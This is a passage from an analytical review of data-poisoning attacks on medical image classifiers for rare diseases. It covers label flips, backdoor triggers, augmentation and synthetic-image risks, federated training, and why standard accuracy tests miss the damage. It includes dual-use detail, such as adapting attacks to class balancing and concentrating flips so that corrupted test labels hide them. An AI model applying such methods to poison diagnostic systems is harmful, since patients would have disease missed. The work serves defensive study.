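Balancing can also interfere with an attack that depends on the details of training. In gradient matching, a type of clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters a few training images so that their combined effect on the network resembles the effect of training it to misclassify one chosen image. Resampling or class weights change how strongly each altered image affects the network, so their combined effect no longer matches the intended one.

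Mishra, He and Wang (2023) found in *Towards Effective Data Poisoning for Imbalanced Classification* that poisoning attacks are less effective on imbalanced data when they don't account for the balancing method used in training. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, adapting the attack to the balancing method improved its success by up to 32% with resampling and up to 51% with class weights.

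Class balancing is therefore an unreliable defence against gradient matching because it fails when the attacker accounts for it. The result also provides little evidence about ordinary label flips, which don't depend on matching gradients.

### Copied and interpolated images

The simplest augmentation rotates, crops or mirrors an image and keeps its label. Applying it equally to every class leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged, but using it to enlarge the rare class changes label shares in the same way as oversampling. Making 75 altered copies of each rare-labelled image would turn 30 false-alarm flips into 2,280 mislabelled images, including the originals.

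Rotated and cropped copies of a mislabelled image could do more harm than exact repeats. A network can memorise one mislabelled image without changing its predictions for similar ones, but 76 altered versions cover a wider range of appearances. This is an inference from how networks learn, not a result from an experiment on flipped labels. The copies can also complicate a later search for wrong labels, because each mislabelled image then has near-duplicates with the same wrong label.

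SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new examples between existing ones. It picks a rare-class example *a* and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, *b*, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

new example = *a* + *λ* × (*b* − *a*), with *λ* between 0 and 1

Blending the pixels of two X-rays produces a double exposure, so blending is better suited to measured features or a network's hidden features than to raw images. The blended example gets the rare label even if one or both of the originals were mislabelled.

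After 30 false-alarm flips, 23% of the rare-labelled images in the running example are mislabelled. If SMOTE paired these images at random, 41% of the new examples would be made from at least one mislabelled image. A developer would need 9,740 new examples to equalise the classes, so about 4,000 of them would be affected.

SMOTE pairs neighbours, so the result depends on where the mislabelled images lie. If they resemble one another, SMOTE will pair most of them with each other, and the new examples will fill one region of healthy-looking images with rare labels. If they lie among real cases, many new examples will fall between healthy and diseased images, which blurs the boundary between the classes.

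Omission flips don't spread this way, because SMOTE doesn't use images labeled as the common class to create new rare-class examples. They do reduce the variety of the rare class. In the running example, the attacker relabels 30 early-stage images, which cuts their share of the rare class from 35% to 7%, so the synthetic examples will mostly show later stages.

*Combined Cleaning and Resampling Algorithm for Multi-Class Imbalanced Data with Label Noise* (2020) lists data poisoning as one cause of wrong labels and notes that relatively few papers study how label noise affects classifiers trained on imbalanced data.

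### Mixing images

Stronger kinds of augmentation mix images from different classes, along with their labels. Mixup blends two whole images, so a blend of 70% mole and 30% melanoma is labeled in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights their labels by area. Two related methods work on one image at a time. Cutout erases a patch, and MaxUp creates several altered versions and trains on the one the network handles worst.

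In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested these methods on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. In the first experiment, they added a small patch to images in one class without changing the labels, then measured how often the patch made the network assign images from another class to that one.

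When every image in the target class had the patch, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with ordinary training or mixup, and 36% with CutMix. Accuracy on clean images rose from 85% to 94% with CutMix, probably because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise the class. When a tenth of the class had the patch, the attack succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary training, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix. CutMix often cuts the patch apart or covers it, while mixup leaves it faintly visible in the blend.

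The second experiment used gradient matching with 1% of the dataset poisoned. In the adapted version, the attacker knew which augmentation the developer would use and accounted for it.

| Augmentation | Success, basic attack | Success, adapted attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
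| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Mixing and erasing reduced poisoning in every row, but the paper's title overstates the result, because the two methods that reduced the basic attack's success rate to 5% also lowered accuracy by about five and six percentage points. This was still a better tradeoff than differentially private training, which adds noise to every update of the network. At a noise level that reduced the adapted attack's success rate to 40%, accuracy was only 81.6%.

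Each figure comes from about 20 runs, so a single run can account for a gap of five points. The targets were also chosen at random, a common practice that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* An average over random targets can hide images that are much easier to attack, and images of a rare disease might be among them.

Borgnia and colleagues tested neither rare classes nor flipped labels. Mixup is known to make wrong labels harder to memorise, which should help against isolated flips. However, Feldman's theory suggests that a network may also need to memorise the only correct example of an unusual appearance, and mixup doesn't distinguish that example from a flipped label. In the running example, a rare-labelled image would be mixed with a common-labelled one about 99% of the time, which would dilute its label. This would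 affect right and wrong rare labels equally, so 23% of them would still be wrong.

CutMix itself can also create many wrong labels when lesions are small. If the pasted rectangle covers 30% of an image, the mixed label is 30% "diseased" whether or not the rectangle contains the lesion. A tiny lesion at a random position would be missing from about 70% of such rectangles.

### Synthetic images of rare diseases

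Image generators could help most with rare diseases, where they also depend most heavily on a few original images. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents EndoRare, which creates many images of a rare lesion from a single reference image.

EndoRare starts with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. The developers trained this model on images and reports of common conditions. For a rare lesion, EndoRare learns a compact code for the lesion's identity from the reference image, then varies features that don't determine the diagnosis.

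The results were good on all four conditions tested. At a false-positive rate of 20%, a classifier trained with the synthetic images detected 98.8% of the rare lesions, 8.8 percentage points more than one trained with conventional augmentation. Its average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare classes, was 0.708, compared with 0.612 when using the best competing generator.

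This efficiency means that one image can determine everything the classifier learns from the synthetic data. If a developer picks a reference at random from the 130 rare-labelled images in the running example, 30 of which are wrong, there is a 23% chance that every synthetic image will show the wrong thing. A generator trained on all 130 images might instead reproduce the errors in proportion, making about 2,250 of the 9,740 images needed to balance the classes wrong. That number could be lower if the generator smoothed out the unusual images, or higher if it copied some of them repeatedly.

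Expert review offers some protection. Gastroenterologists rated 700 generated images for realism and for whether they showed the right condition, and EndoRare averaged 2.32 out of 3. Reviewers would probably notice a reference image of an obviously different lesion. They might miss a common polyp labelled as juvenile polyposis or a calcifying fibrous tumour, since both are easy to mistake for routine benign polyps, according to Yu and colleagues.

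The synthetic images also affected human readers. Five novice endoscopists trained first with one real image per condition and then with synthetic ones. Their average sensitivity rose from 5% to 70% for juvenile polyposis and from 10% to 100% for calcifying fibrous tumours. Some of this gain may come from practice, since they took the same test twice. Still, a wrong reference image could plausibly mislead trainees as well as classifiers.

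Synthetic images can replace the real ones entirely. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 103 rare genetic conditions in children's faces, using 100 synthetic images per condition, made from a few real photographs. The FaceNet network's best accuracy was 13.3% with synthetic images and 9.9% with real ones. DenseNet was less accurate with synthetic images (11.5%) than with real ones (15.9%). Random guessing would be about 1% accurate.

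Feng and colleagues ranked the synthetic images by their similarity to the real photographs of each condition and trained on the highest-ranked ones first. Most networks performed best with around 8,000 images and much worse with 10,000, so the low-ranked images seem to have done harm. But if one of five real photographs showed the wrong condition, this ranking wouldn't catch the error, because synthetic images made from that photograph would resemble the photographs used to rank them.

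Feng and colleagues also see synthetic faces as a way to share training data without exposing patients. If a hospital shared only the synthetic images, other developers couldn't check the originals, and correcting a label at the hospital wouldn't correct the copies. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested a poisoned reference image, so these consequences for medical images are inferences and calculations.

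An attacker may not need to change the dataset. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes three backdoors inserted through the augmentation step and urges developers to inspect any third-party augmentation code. Checking the stored images and labels would not reveal such an attack, because the corruption appears only when the code alters the images during training.

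## What has been shown on medical images?

The medical experiment closest to poisoning a rare disease used a common disease, pneumonia, in patient groups of very different sizes. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) changed chest X-ray labels from pneumonia to no pneumonia in one age or sex group at a time, then measured how often the trained networks missed pneumonia. Other researchers have planted backdoors in classifiers for skin, brain and bone images, or attacked models that hospitals train jointly. None of these experiments varied how rare a disease was.

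### Omission flips in one group of patients

Kulkarni and colleagues used 26,684 X-rays from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, setting aside 5,520 for testing and using the other 21,164 for training and validation. Radiologists had labelled the images for signs of pneumonia, so the original labels should be more reliable than those that software extracts from reports.

They defined 17 groups: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group, they changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its pneumonia labels to "no finding" and left every other label alone. They trained five networks at each setting, for a total of 510 poisoned networks. They changed labels in both the training and validation sets, as would happen if an attacker reached the dataset before the developer divided it, but kept the test labels correct.

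The clearest results came from patients aged 0–20, who accounted for 6% of the training images. As the flip fraction rose from 0% to 75%, the networks missed significantly more pneumonia in this group. The false omission rate, which is the share of patients with a negative result who have pneumonia, also rose significantly. Neither the group's AUROC nor overall performance changed significantly.

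This pattern fits the earlier calculations. In an ideal model, flipping 75% of a group's positive labels at random multiplies the group's posteriors by 0.25. This leaves the order of patients within the group unchanged, but it can move some of them below the threshold for a positive result. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. If that threshold were 0.2 for all patients, a young patient with a clean posterior of 0.6 would now score 0.15 and be missed, while an adult with the same clean posterior would still score 0.6.

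This requires the network to recognise that a patient is young. Kulkarni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks estimated age and sex from chest X-rays, so their network could plausibly do the same.

The damage was also hard to see by comparing groups, because the networks had originally missed less pneumonia in young patients than in patients overall. The young patients' miss rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate with half the labels flipped, and 5 points above it with 75% flipped. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a developer who compared the groups might have concluded that the network missed pneumonia about as often in young patients as in patients overall.

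The lack of a significant difference does not show that AUROC was unchanged. The test set had 415 images of patients aged 0–20, only some of which showed pneumonia, and there were five networks per setting, so a modest drop could have gone undetected.

Flipping every pneumonia label among young patients finally reduced the group's AUROC, from 0.01 above the overall figure to 0.05 below it. This loss is surprisingly small, because a model that recognised young patients perfectly would have learned that none of them had pneumonia and would have had no basis for ranking them. The real networks presumably still used what they had learned about pneumonia from adults.

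### Do the effects carry over to other hospitals?

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the poisoned networks on CheXpert and MIMIC, two large chest X-ray collections from other hospitals, and concluded that the networks remained biased on these images.

A poisoned network might have learned to miss pneumonia in young patients only when they were imaged with one hospital's equipment. The external results make that less likely, and they suggest that a hospital could acquire the bias by adopting a network trained elsewhere.

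The exact size of the effect is less certain if the external tests used the labels supplied with those collections. Most of these labels come from software that reads radiology reports, and Lin and colleagues found that such labels are often wrong about pneumonia. A network that correctly rejected an image wrongly labelled as positive would be counted as missing a case. Such errors could obscure a difference between groups, or create one if they were more common at some ages.

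### Are smaller patient groups more vulnerable?

The draft reported that smaller groups in the training data were more vulnerable. Its abstract presented this as a main finding but wrongly described vulnerability as "directly correlated" with a group's representation. The published abstract omits the claim and instead emphasises that the attacks harmed the targeted group without affecting overall performance, and that the bias persisted on external datasets.

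The evidence for the original claim depends heavily on how the draft measured vulnerability. Kulkarni and colleagues used regression to estimate how much performance changed with the flip fraction, in the targeted group and in all patients. They defined vulnerability as the absolute difference between the two coefficients. The rank correlation between vulnerability and group size was −0.88 for AUROC, −0.87 for false negatives and −0.74 for false omissions, where −1 would mean that every smaller group was more vulnerable than every larger one.

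There were exceptions. For false negatives, females aged 0–20 were less vulnerable than males of the same age, although they had fewer training images. The least vulnerable subgroup was women aged 20–40, which was only the fifth largest of the ten.

The draft's measure tends to make small groups look more vulnerable because the overall result includes the targeted group. Suppose an attack raises the miss rate by 20 points in whichever group it targets, affects nobody else, and pneumonia is equally common in all groups. If the targeted group has 44% of the patients, the overall miss rate rises by 8.8 points, which is 11.2 less than the group's 20-point increase. If it has 1%, the overall rate rises by 0.2 points, and the difference is 19.8. The smaller group appears more vulnerable even though the harm is the same. A rank correlation uses only the order of these differences, so this effect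 alone could produce a correlation near −1.

Small test samples add to the problem. The table lists the ten subgroups by size, with the draft's vulnerability values for false negatives.

| Subgroup | Training and validation images | Test images | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 80 | 119 | 32 | 0.0122 |
| Men over 80 | 128 | 18 | 0.0402 |
| Females 0–20 | 503 | 137 | 0.0061 |
| Males 0–20 | 741 | 278 | 0.0154 |
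| Women 60–80 | 1,994 | 516 | 0.0011 |
| Women 20–40 | 2,386 | 615 | 0.0005 |
| Men 20–40 | 3,004 | 860 | 0.0019 |
| Men 60–80 | 3,008 | 733 | 0.0013 |
| Women 40–60 | 4,245 | 971 | 0.0007 |
| Men 40–60 | 5,036 | 1,360 | 0.0014 |

If six of the 18 men over 80 in the test set had pneumonia, one more missed case would raise the miss rate for that group by 17 percentage points. Because the measure takes an absolute value, random changes in either direction count as vulnerability. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the results for patients over 80 lack statistical power.

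The correlation also comes mostly from the youngest and oldest patients. Among the six subgroups aged 20–80, whose sizes differ by a factor of 2.5, the rank correlation calculated from the table is about +0.3, so there is no sign that smaller subgroups were more vulnerable, though six are too few to rule out a size effect. The draft's *p*-values for the correlations, all below 0.001, are probably too low because the 17 groups overlap (a 15-year-old girl, for example, belongs to three of them).

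Female patients and patients aged 40–60 had almost the same number of training images (9,247 and 9,281, each about 44% of the total), so group size cannot explain why attacks on them had different effects. Attacks on female patients significantly increased the group's missed cases without significantly affecting overall performance. When attacks on the 40–60 group significantly changed that group's results, overall performance usually changed significantly too.

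Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that anatomy might matter, since the most vulnerable groups in their draft differed most from the majority. They also propose that middle-sized groups could be protected by the features they share with the majority. Work on other data similarly found that a group is easier to poison when the network can separate it from correctly labelled examples. A child's chest looks different from an adult's, but the chests of a 55-year-old and a 65-year-old may look much the same.

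On the whole, the experiments are good evidence that an attacker can make a chest X-ray classifier miss disease in one chosen group, but weak evidence that this is easier when the group is small.

### A patient group is not a disease class

Even a firm result about group size would not apply directly to rare diseases. When Kulkarni and colleagues flipped every pneumonia label in patients aged 0–20, the networks could still learn what pneumonia looks like from the other 94% of the images. A rare disease class has no comparable set of correctly labelled images elsewhere in the dataset.

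The protection that other groups provided may explain why AUROC fell so little. If so, the same flip fraction could do more damage when a rare disease has its own label, but the experiment did not test this.

An attack on a patient group succeeds only if the network learns two rules for the same disease, one for the targeted patients and one for everyone else, whereas an omission attack on a whole disease class needs only one rule. But good overall results for that disease can then no longer hide the attack, because any test that reports the rare disease separately would show the damage.

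Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment is therefore most relevant to an unusual presentation of a common disease, or to a common disease in patients the dataset under-represents. It shows that omission flips can work on real medical images, but not how many an attacker would need for a rare class.

### Backdoors in skin, brain and bone images

Researchers have reported high success rates for backdoor attacks on medical images, but they tested them on classes of similar size. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks to find brain tumours in MRI slices and malignant lesions in photographs of skin. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, used images of skin lesions and bone X-rays.

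| Images | Clean classes | Poisoned images | Intended error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI (Nikulins and colleagues) | Tumour, no tumour | 10% | Healthy to tumour | 96–100% |
| Skin, pen marks (Nikulins and colleagues) | 3,350 benign, 3,350 malignant | 335 | Benign to malignant | 96% |
| Skin, added patches (Baniecki and Biecek) | 25,331 training images, split about evenly | One marked copy of each image | Either direction | 82–97% |
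| Bone X-rays (Baniecki and Biecek) | 36,808 training images, split about 40:60 | One marked copy of each image | Either direction | 75–96% |

Nikulins and colleagues compared two triggers on the brain images: a slight change to the black background and a subtle distortion of the whole picture. The background change made three types of network misclassify all 150 triggered test images, and the distortion made one type misclassify 96% of them. Medical images may be unusually suited to such triggers because many have the same uniform background. The results could somewhat overstate how well the triggers work if slices from one patient's scan appeared in both training and test data, since neighbouring slices look alike.

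The pen marks are more interesting for rare diseases because doctors had drawn them for ordinary clinical reasons. Nikulins and colleagues found 335 marked images in the ISIC skin archive, 294 benign and 41 malignant, and labelled all of them malignant, so only 294 labels were wrong. Their "10%" is the marked images' share of the malignant class, which is 5% of the dataset. The trained network reached 95% test accuracy but classified 96% of the marked test images as malignant. If the test set had its proportional share of marked images, that figure is based on about 34 of them.

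A mark like this can also become a trigger by accident. In the original labels, 88% of the marked images were benign, so a network trained on them might treat a pen mark as evidence that a lesion is benign. Small classes are especially vulnerable to such coincidences. If a clinic placed a ruler beside 60 of the 115 dermatofibromas in HAM10000 and beside few other lesions, the ruler would appear in more than half of the class.

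Baniecki and Biecek studied networks that explain a diagnosis by showing which patches of the image resemble learned examples. They found that a backdoor could also mislead someone who checks those explanations. The attack lowered the networks' ordinary accuracy by between zero and 6.4 percentage points. The type of network that was most accurate without the backdoor was also the easiest to attack on both kinds of image.

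Baniecki and Biecek tested a much more powerful attacker than one who can only corrupt a dataset. They continued training an already trained network, using a purpose-built loss function and a copy of every training image with the trigger added. Their success rates are evidence about networks obtained from an untrustworthy supplier, but are little help in judging whether a few poisoned images in a hospital archive would work.

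Neither study can settle how rarity affects backdoors. Baniecki and Biecek treated moles as benign and merged the other eight skin diagnoses into a "malignant" class of about equal size, so their results don't show how well the backdoor worked on each rare disease. In HAM10000, for example, dermatofibromas make up only 3.5% of the images that aren't moles. A trigger that worked on every other diagnosis but never on dermatofibromas would still succeed on 96.5% of the merged class.

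The poisoning rate doesn't transfer easily to rare classes either. A 10% rate means 335 poisoned images in a class of 3,350 but only about 12 among the dermatofibromas, which may be too few for a network to learn a pen mark that varies in shape and colour. Pang and colleagues' clean-label attacks on everyday photographs often failed for a similar reason when the target class was rare.

Nikulins and colleagues' triggers made healthy patients look ill. This suits the insurance fraud they describe, where someone uses a manipulated scan to claim for a disease they don't have. A trigger that hides a rare disease is more dangerous for patients, and *RPP*'s results on handwritten digits suggest that class imbalance is more likely to help this kind of attack. Baniecki and Biecek's triggers worked in both directions, but their success rates combine the two.

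### Training shared between hospitals

Hospitals can use federated learning to pool rare cases without sharing images. Each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own patients' images and sends the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round. Since the other participants never see the images, they can't check the labels.

*Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (2025), by a group linked to the University of Amsterdam, describes an attack on federated learning. The attack uses attention maps, which highlight the regions that most influence a network's prediction, to choose which parts of an image to alter, and its strength is adjusted to keep it inconspicuous. The group tested it on COVID-19 chest X-rays, microscope images of lymph nodes and HAM10000, and reported 44.49% lower test accuracy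 with limited changes to the images.

This large effect on overall accuracy isn't evidence about rare diseases. The six smaller classes in HAM10000 make up 33% of the images, and the rest are moles. Misclassifying every image in the smaller classes would therefore reduce accuracy by at most 33 points. If the reported figure means percentage points and applies to that dataset, the attack must have caused errors on many moles too. An attack that affected only dermatofibromas could reduce accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

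Calculation is an easier way to examine whether a hospital that holds most cases of a rare disease gains most of the influence over how a shared network learns it. Suppose the two sites behind HAM10000 trained a network together. If each took one training step on all its images and the server weighted each site by its number of images, the result would match a step on the pooled dataset. A site's influence on a class would then roughly equal its share of that class's labels. The table shows how many omission flips the site with the most images would need to relabel half of each class.

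| Diagnosis | Main site | Site's share of the class | Flips to reach half the class | Share of the site's own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | Vienna | 88% | 3,353 | 43% |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | Queensland | 90% | 164 | 7% |
| Vascular lesion | Vienna | 98% | 71 | 0.9% |
| Dermatofibroma | Vienna | 74% | 58 | 0.7% |

One site also dominates the common class, but a dishonest site would have to change fewer labels to corrupt a rare one. Vienna could relabel half of all the vascular lesions by changing fewer than 1% of its own labels, and Queensland would have only three correctly labelled examples to counter them.

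This link between labels and influence is weaker in real federated training, because hospitals usually take many training steps before each averaging round and their networks diverge. Queensland supplies 90% of the actinic keratosis and Bowen's images but only 23% of all images, so averaging could dilute what its network has learned about these lesions. That would reduce both the damage from its wrong labels and the benefit of its correct ones.

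Class balancing within each hospital can instead give a site with very few cases more influence than those cases would justify, through false-alarm flips. Queensland has three vascular lesions. If it mislabelled three healthy images as vascular lesions and balanced its classes locally, those three would carry half of the class's weight at Queensland. After averaging, they would carry about 11% of the class's weight across both sites, compared with 2% if the sites had pooled their images and balanced them together.

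These figures assume that a dishonest hospital changes only its labels. A hospital that also manipulated the weights it sent to the server could have more influence than expected from its share of the images.

### Accidental label errors as a substitute

Experiments that vary both class size and poisoning have used data other than medical images, such as the digits and photographs in *RPP*. Dahme's truck recordings included a rare class, but he did not vary its size. Accidental label errors in medical datasets are the nearest substitute, because a wrong label affects a network's training in the same way whether or not it was deliberate.

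Such errors can outnumber the flips in a poisoning experiment. In Lin and colleagues' sample, the software produced about five wrong positive labels for lung lesions for every correct one. To match that proportion in the running example of 100 rare cases, an attacker would have to add about 520 false-alarm flips rather than 30.

However, existing results don't show how much these errors harm rare classes. The winning entry in CXR-LT 2024 scored far lower on rare findings than on common ones, but rare findings also have fewer examples and may be harder to recognise. Wrong labels could cause much of the gap or very little. The earlier experiment that deliberately added label noise to chest X-rays isolates the effect of noise from these other causes, but its only classes were normal and abnormal, so it had no rare disease classes.

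It would be useful to train the same network twice on the same long-tailed image dataset, once with labels from software and once with labels from radiologists, and compare its sensitivity for each finding. This can't be done at full scale with the CXR-LT 2026 data, because radiologists reviewed only the development and test images.

Even that comparison would be an imperfect guide to poisoning. Accidental labeling errors occur in both directions and often affect images that are hard to interpret, while an attacker can flip labels in one direction and concentrate on clear cases that look alike. A study of accidental errors could therefore underestimate the harm from a targeted attack. It could also overestimate the harm from random flips if the errors came from one reader's consistent mistakes, which can damage a model more than the same number of random ones.

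## What happens to diagnosis, and why can standard tests miss it?

Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients and 1% of them have a rare disease. The table gives calculated results for an unpoisoned classifier and three poisoned ones.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Negative results that are correct | Positive results that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
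| Unpoisoned | 90% | 95% | 10 | 495 | 99.9% | 15.4% | 94.95% |
| After omission flips | 60% | 95% | 40 | 495 | 99.6% | 10.8% | 94.65% |
| After omission flips, complete failure | 0% | 95% | 100 | 495 | 98.9% | 0% | 94.05% |
| After false-alarm flips | 90% | 85% | 10 | 1,485 | 99.9% | 5.7% | 85.05% |

When sensitivity falls to 60%, the classifier misses 40 of the 100 cases instead of 10. But 99.6% of its negative results are still correct, and 99% would be correct even if it called everyone healthy. A doctor would see one missed case in about 240 negative results, up from one in about 940 before the attack. A patient with a negative result may have no further tests, so the doctor might not learn of the mistake for months.

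False-alarm flips are easier to detect. The classifier flags three times as many healthy patients, so there are now 16 or 17 false alarms for each real case, any of which could lead to another scan or a biopsy. Staff check positive results, so they would probably notice the change. But they might also start to take all the classifier's warnings less seriously, including the correct ones.

Overall accuracy drops by almost ten points after the false-alarm flips but by only 0.3 points when sensitivity falls to 60%. It drops by only 0.9 points even if the model misses every case of the rare class, and missed cases from a class that makes up 1% of the test set can never lower it by more than one point. In a test of 2,000 images, chance alone can move an accuracy of 95% by about a point in either direction.

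### Why small tests hide the loss

Measuring sensitivity separately for the rare class avoids this problem, but the test set may contain few images of the disease. Suppose a model detects 18 of 20 cases before poisoning and 14 of 20 afterwards. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true sensitivity reasonably compatible with each result, are about 70–97% and 48–85%.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison would also be inconclusive. If both models were tested on the same 20 images, the poisoned one might miss four cases that the clean one caught and catch none that the clean one missed. If the models were equally accurate, four changed results would split that unevenly by chance one time in eight. A developer would need about 62 diseased patients in each of two separate tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to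 70%. At a prevalence of 1%, that means about 6,200 patients per test.

This also assumes that the developer has an unpoisoned model for comparison. Without one, the developer could easily attribute a sensitivity of 70% to the ordinary difficulty of recognising a rare disease.

Real tests of rare findings often include few positive cases. In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) tested a chest X-ray model on 1,047 images from a cardiac intensive care unit in India. Only 27 of the images (2.6%) showed pneumoperitoneum, which is free air in the abdominal cavity. Thirty showed a shift of the structures between the lungs, 37 showed a fracture and 54 showed a collapsed lung.

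The CARE-X model detected 24 of 27 pneumoperitoneum cases, a sensitivity of 0.89 with a 95% interval of about 72–96%. If poisoning made the model miss four more cases, the interval would be about 55–87%. Ranjit and colleagues had chosen the model's decision threshold on the same images they used to test it, so they repeated the analysis with separate images for each step. Sensitivity for pneumoperitoneum fell by 0.038, a difference of one patient, which was the largest change for any condition.

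The same evaluation shows how misleading accuracy can be. MedGemma, an existing medical model that Ranjit and colleagues used for comparison, missed all 27 cases of pneumoperitoneum but had a specificity of 1.00, so its accuracy was about 97%. The CARE-X model found 24 of the cases but was about 94% accurate. Twenty-seven cases were enough to reveal MedGemma's complete failure, since a model that misses all of them very probably has a true sensitivity below 13%, but so few cases would not reliably reveal a partial loss of sensitivity.

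### Test labels from the same corrupted source

Developers often create a test set by setting aside part of their dataset. If an attacker corrupts the labels before this split, the test labels will contain the same kind of errors as the training labels. Correct test labels revealed the damage in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment, but a real developer might not have them.

The effect of wrong test labels depends on whether the model's mistakes match them. The table shows calculated results for a test set of 100 diseased and 9,900 healthy patients in which 30 labels are wrong.

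| Wrong test labels | Model's behaviour | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 omission flips at random | Misses 40 cases, unrelated to the flips | 60% | 60% |
| 30 omission flips within one appearance | Misses those 30 cases and 10 others | 60% | 86% |
| 30 false-alarm flips at random | Flags 5% of healthy patients | 90% | 70% |
| 30 false-alarm flips within one appearance | Flags all 30 | 90% | 92% |

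Random omission flips leave fewer cases to test on, but they don't bias the measured sensitivity. Concentrated omission flips inflate it, because the test counts 30 of the 40 missed patients as correctly diagnosed healthy people. Random false-alarm flips make a good model look worse than it is, which might prompt someone to check the labels, but when the flips are concentrated, the test counts 30 false alarms as detected cases.

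Ordinary labelling errors can have a similar effect. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. The classifier's training labels and the test images came from the same public collection. When both the label and the classifier missed the disease, students who also missed it were marked correct, and students who spotted it were marked wrong.

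The classifier raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the collection's labels. Measured against the judgments of a separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees, accuracy on the 27 images that the panel considered clear rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. The panel found disease in five of the 25 knees that the collection labelled healthy, but judged none of the 25 labelled diseased to be healthy.

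This shows that the choice of labels can change a study's conclusion, but it is weak evidence about which labels were right. The panel members often disagreed with one another and classed 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate. Their grades were also more severe overall than the collection's, which could explain the five additional cases.

### What other tests can and cannot reveal

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the patients who score 0.7 have the disease. Random omission flips worsen calibration by lowering the scores of unmistakable cases, to about 0.7 at a flip fraction of 30%. If the test labels are correct, a developer will find that almost all the patients scoring about 0.7 are ill. But if the attacker also flipped the test labels at the same rate, 70% of those patients will have the rare label and the calibration will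 look perfect.

Even with correct labels, a common measure of calibration can miss the problem because it averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies across all patients. If 100 unmistakable cases among 10,000 patients each score 0.3 too low, the average gap is only 0.003. A larger gap wouldn't prove poisoning, because it can also arise when developers deliberately raise rare-class scores by balancing the classes, or when disease is more or less common at a new hospital than in the training data.

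Sensitivity for each class is the most direct check for omission flips that affect a whole disease. It can fall even when AUROC stays the same, as happened in the chest X-ray attack on young patients. It is less useful when the flips target only one appearance of the disease. If a tenth of cases share that appearance and the model now misses all of them, sensitivity might fall from 90% to 81%, a difference of about two cases in a test set with 20 cases of the disease. Detecting false-alarm flips requires checking specificity as well. A backdoor would not affect any of these measures unless the test images contained the trigger.

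An external test set comes from another source and usually has its own labels, so it can expose errors that the original test set shares with the model. But a poor result doesn't show why the model failed. MedGemma missed every case of pneumoperitoneum in the Indian images, and nobody has suggested it was poisoned. Ranjit and colleagues attribute such failures to differences between the hospital's images and the models' training images.

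External labels can also be wrong. The labels for the Indian images came from clinical reports signed by senior radiologists, and nobody reviewed the images again for the study. If a report missed a case of pneumoperitoneum, the test would count that patient as healthy. With only 27 known cases, a few missed cases could noticeably change the measured sensitivity.

### Longer waits for unflagged patients

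Triage software moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue, which slightly delays the rest. If the software misses a patient's disease, that patient gets no early review and waits slightly longer than they would have without the software.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) used queueing theory to calculate these effects in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which has cleared more than 87 triage devices. In their example of a moderately busy clinic, one radiologist spends an average of 30 minutes on each scan and is occupied 80% of the time.

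Applying their formula to the 10,000 patients above gives the following average waits, assuming that the radiologist always finishes one scan before starting another.

| Queue | Flagged patients | Unflagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| No triage software | — | 120 minutes |
| Unpoisoned classifier | 25 minutes | 126 minutes |
| After omission flips (60% sensitivity) | 25 minutes | 126 minutes |
| After false-alarm flips | 27 minutes | 137 minutes |

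The omission flips barely change the waits for either group, but they move 30 patients from the first group to the second. Each of those patients waits about 100 minutes longer. The average across all patients is 120 minutes in every row, so a department that monitored only the average would not notice these delays.

False alarms delay every patient the software doesn't flag. In one simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues, software prioritised patients with a blocked brain artery, but no software flagged patients with a bleed under the skull. When the software was set to save the most time for patients with a blocked artery, the bleed patients' wait increased by less than about 15 minutes. That delay rose to about 50 minutes as false alarms increased.

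Mastrianni and colleagues had no clinical data to confirm these delays and knew of no earlier work that quantified them. However, *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already found in a simulation that some missed cases were reported much later with triage than without it. Setting a maximum waiting time significantly reduced these delays.

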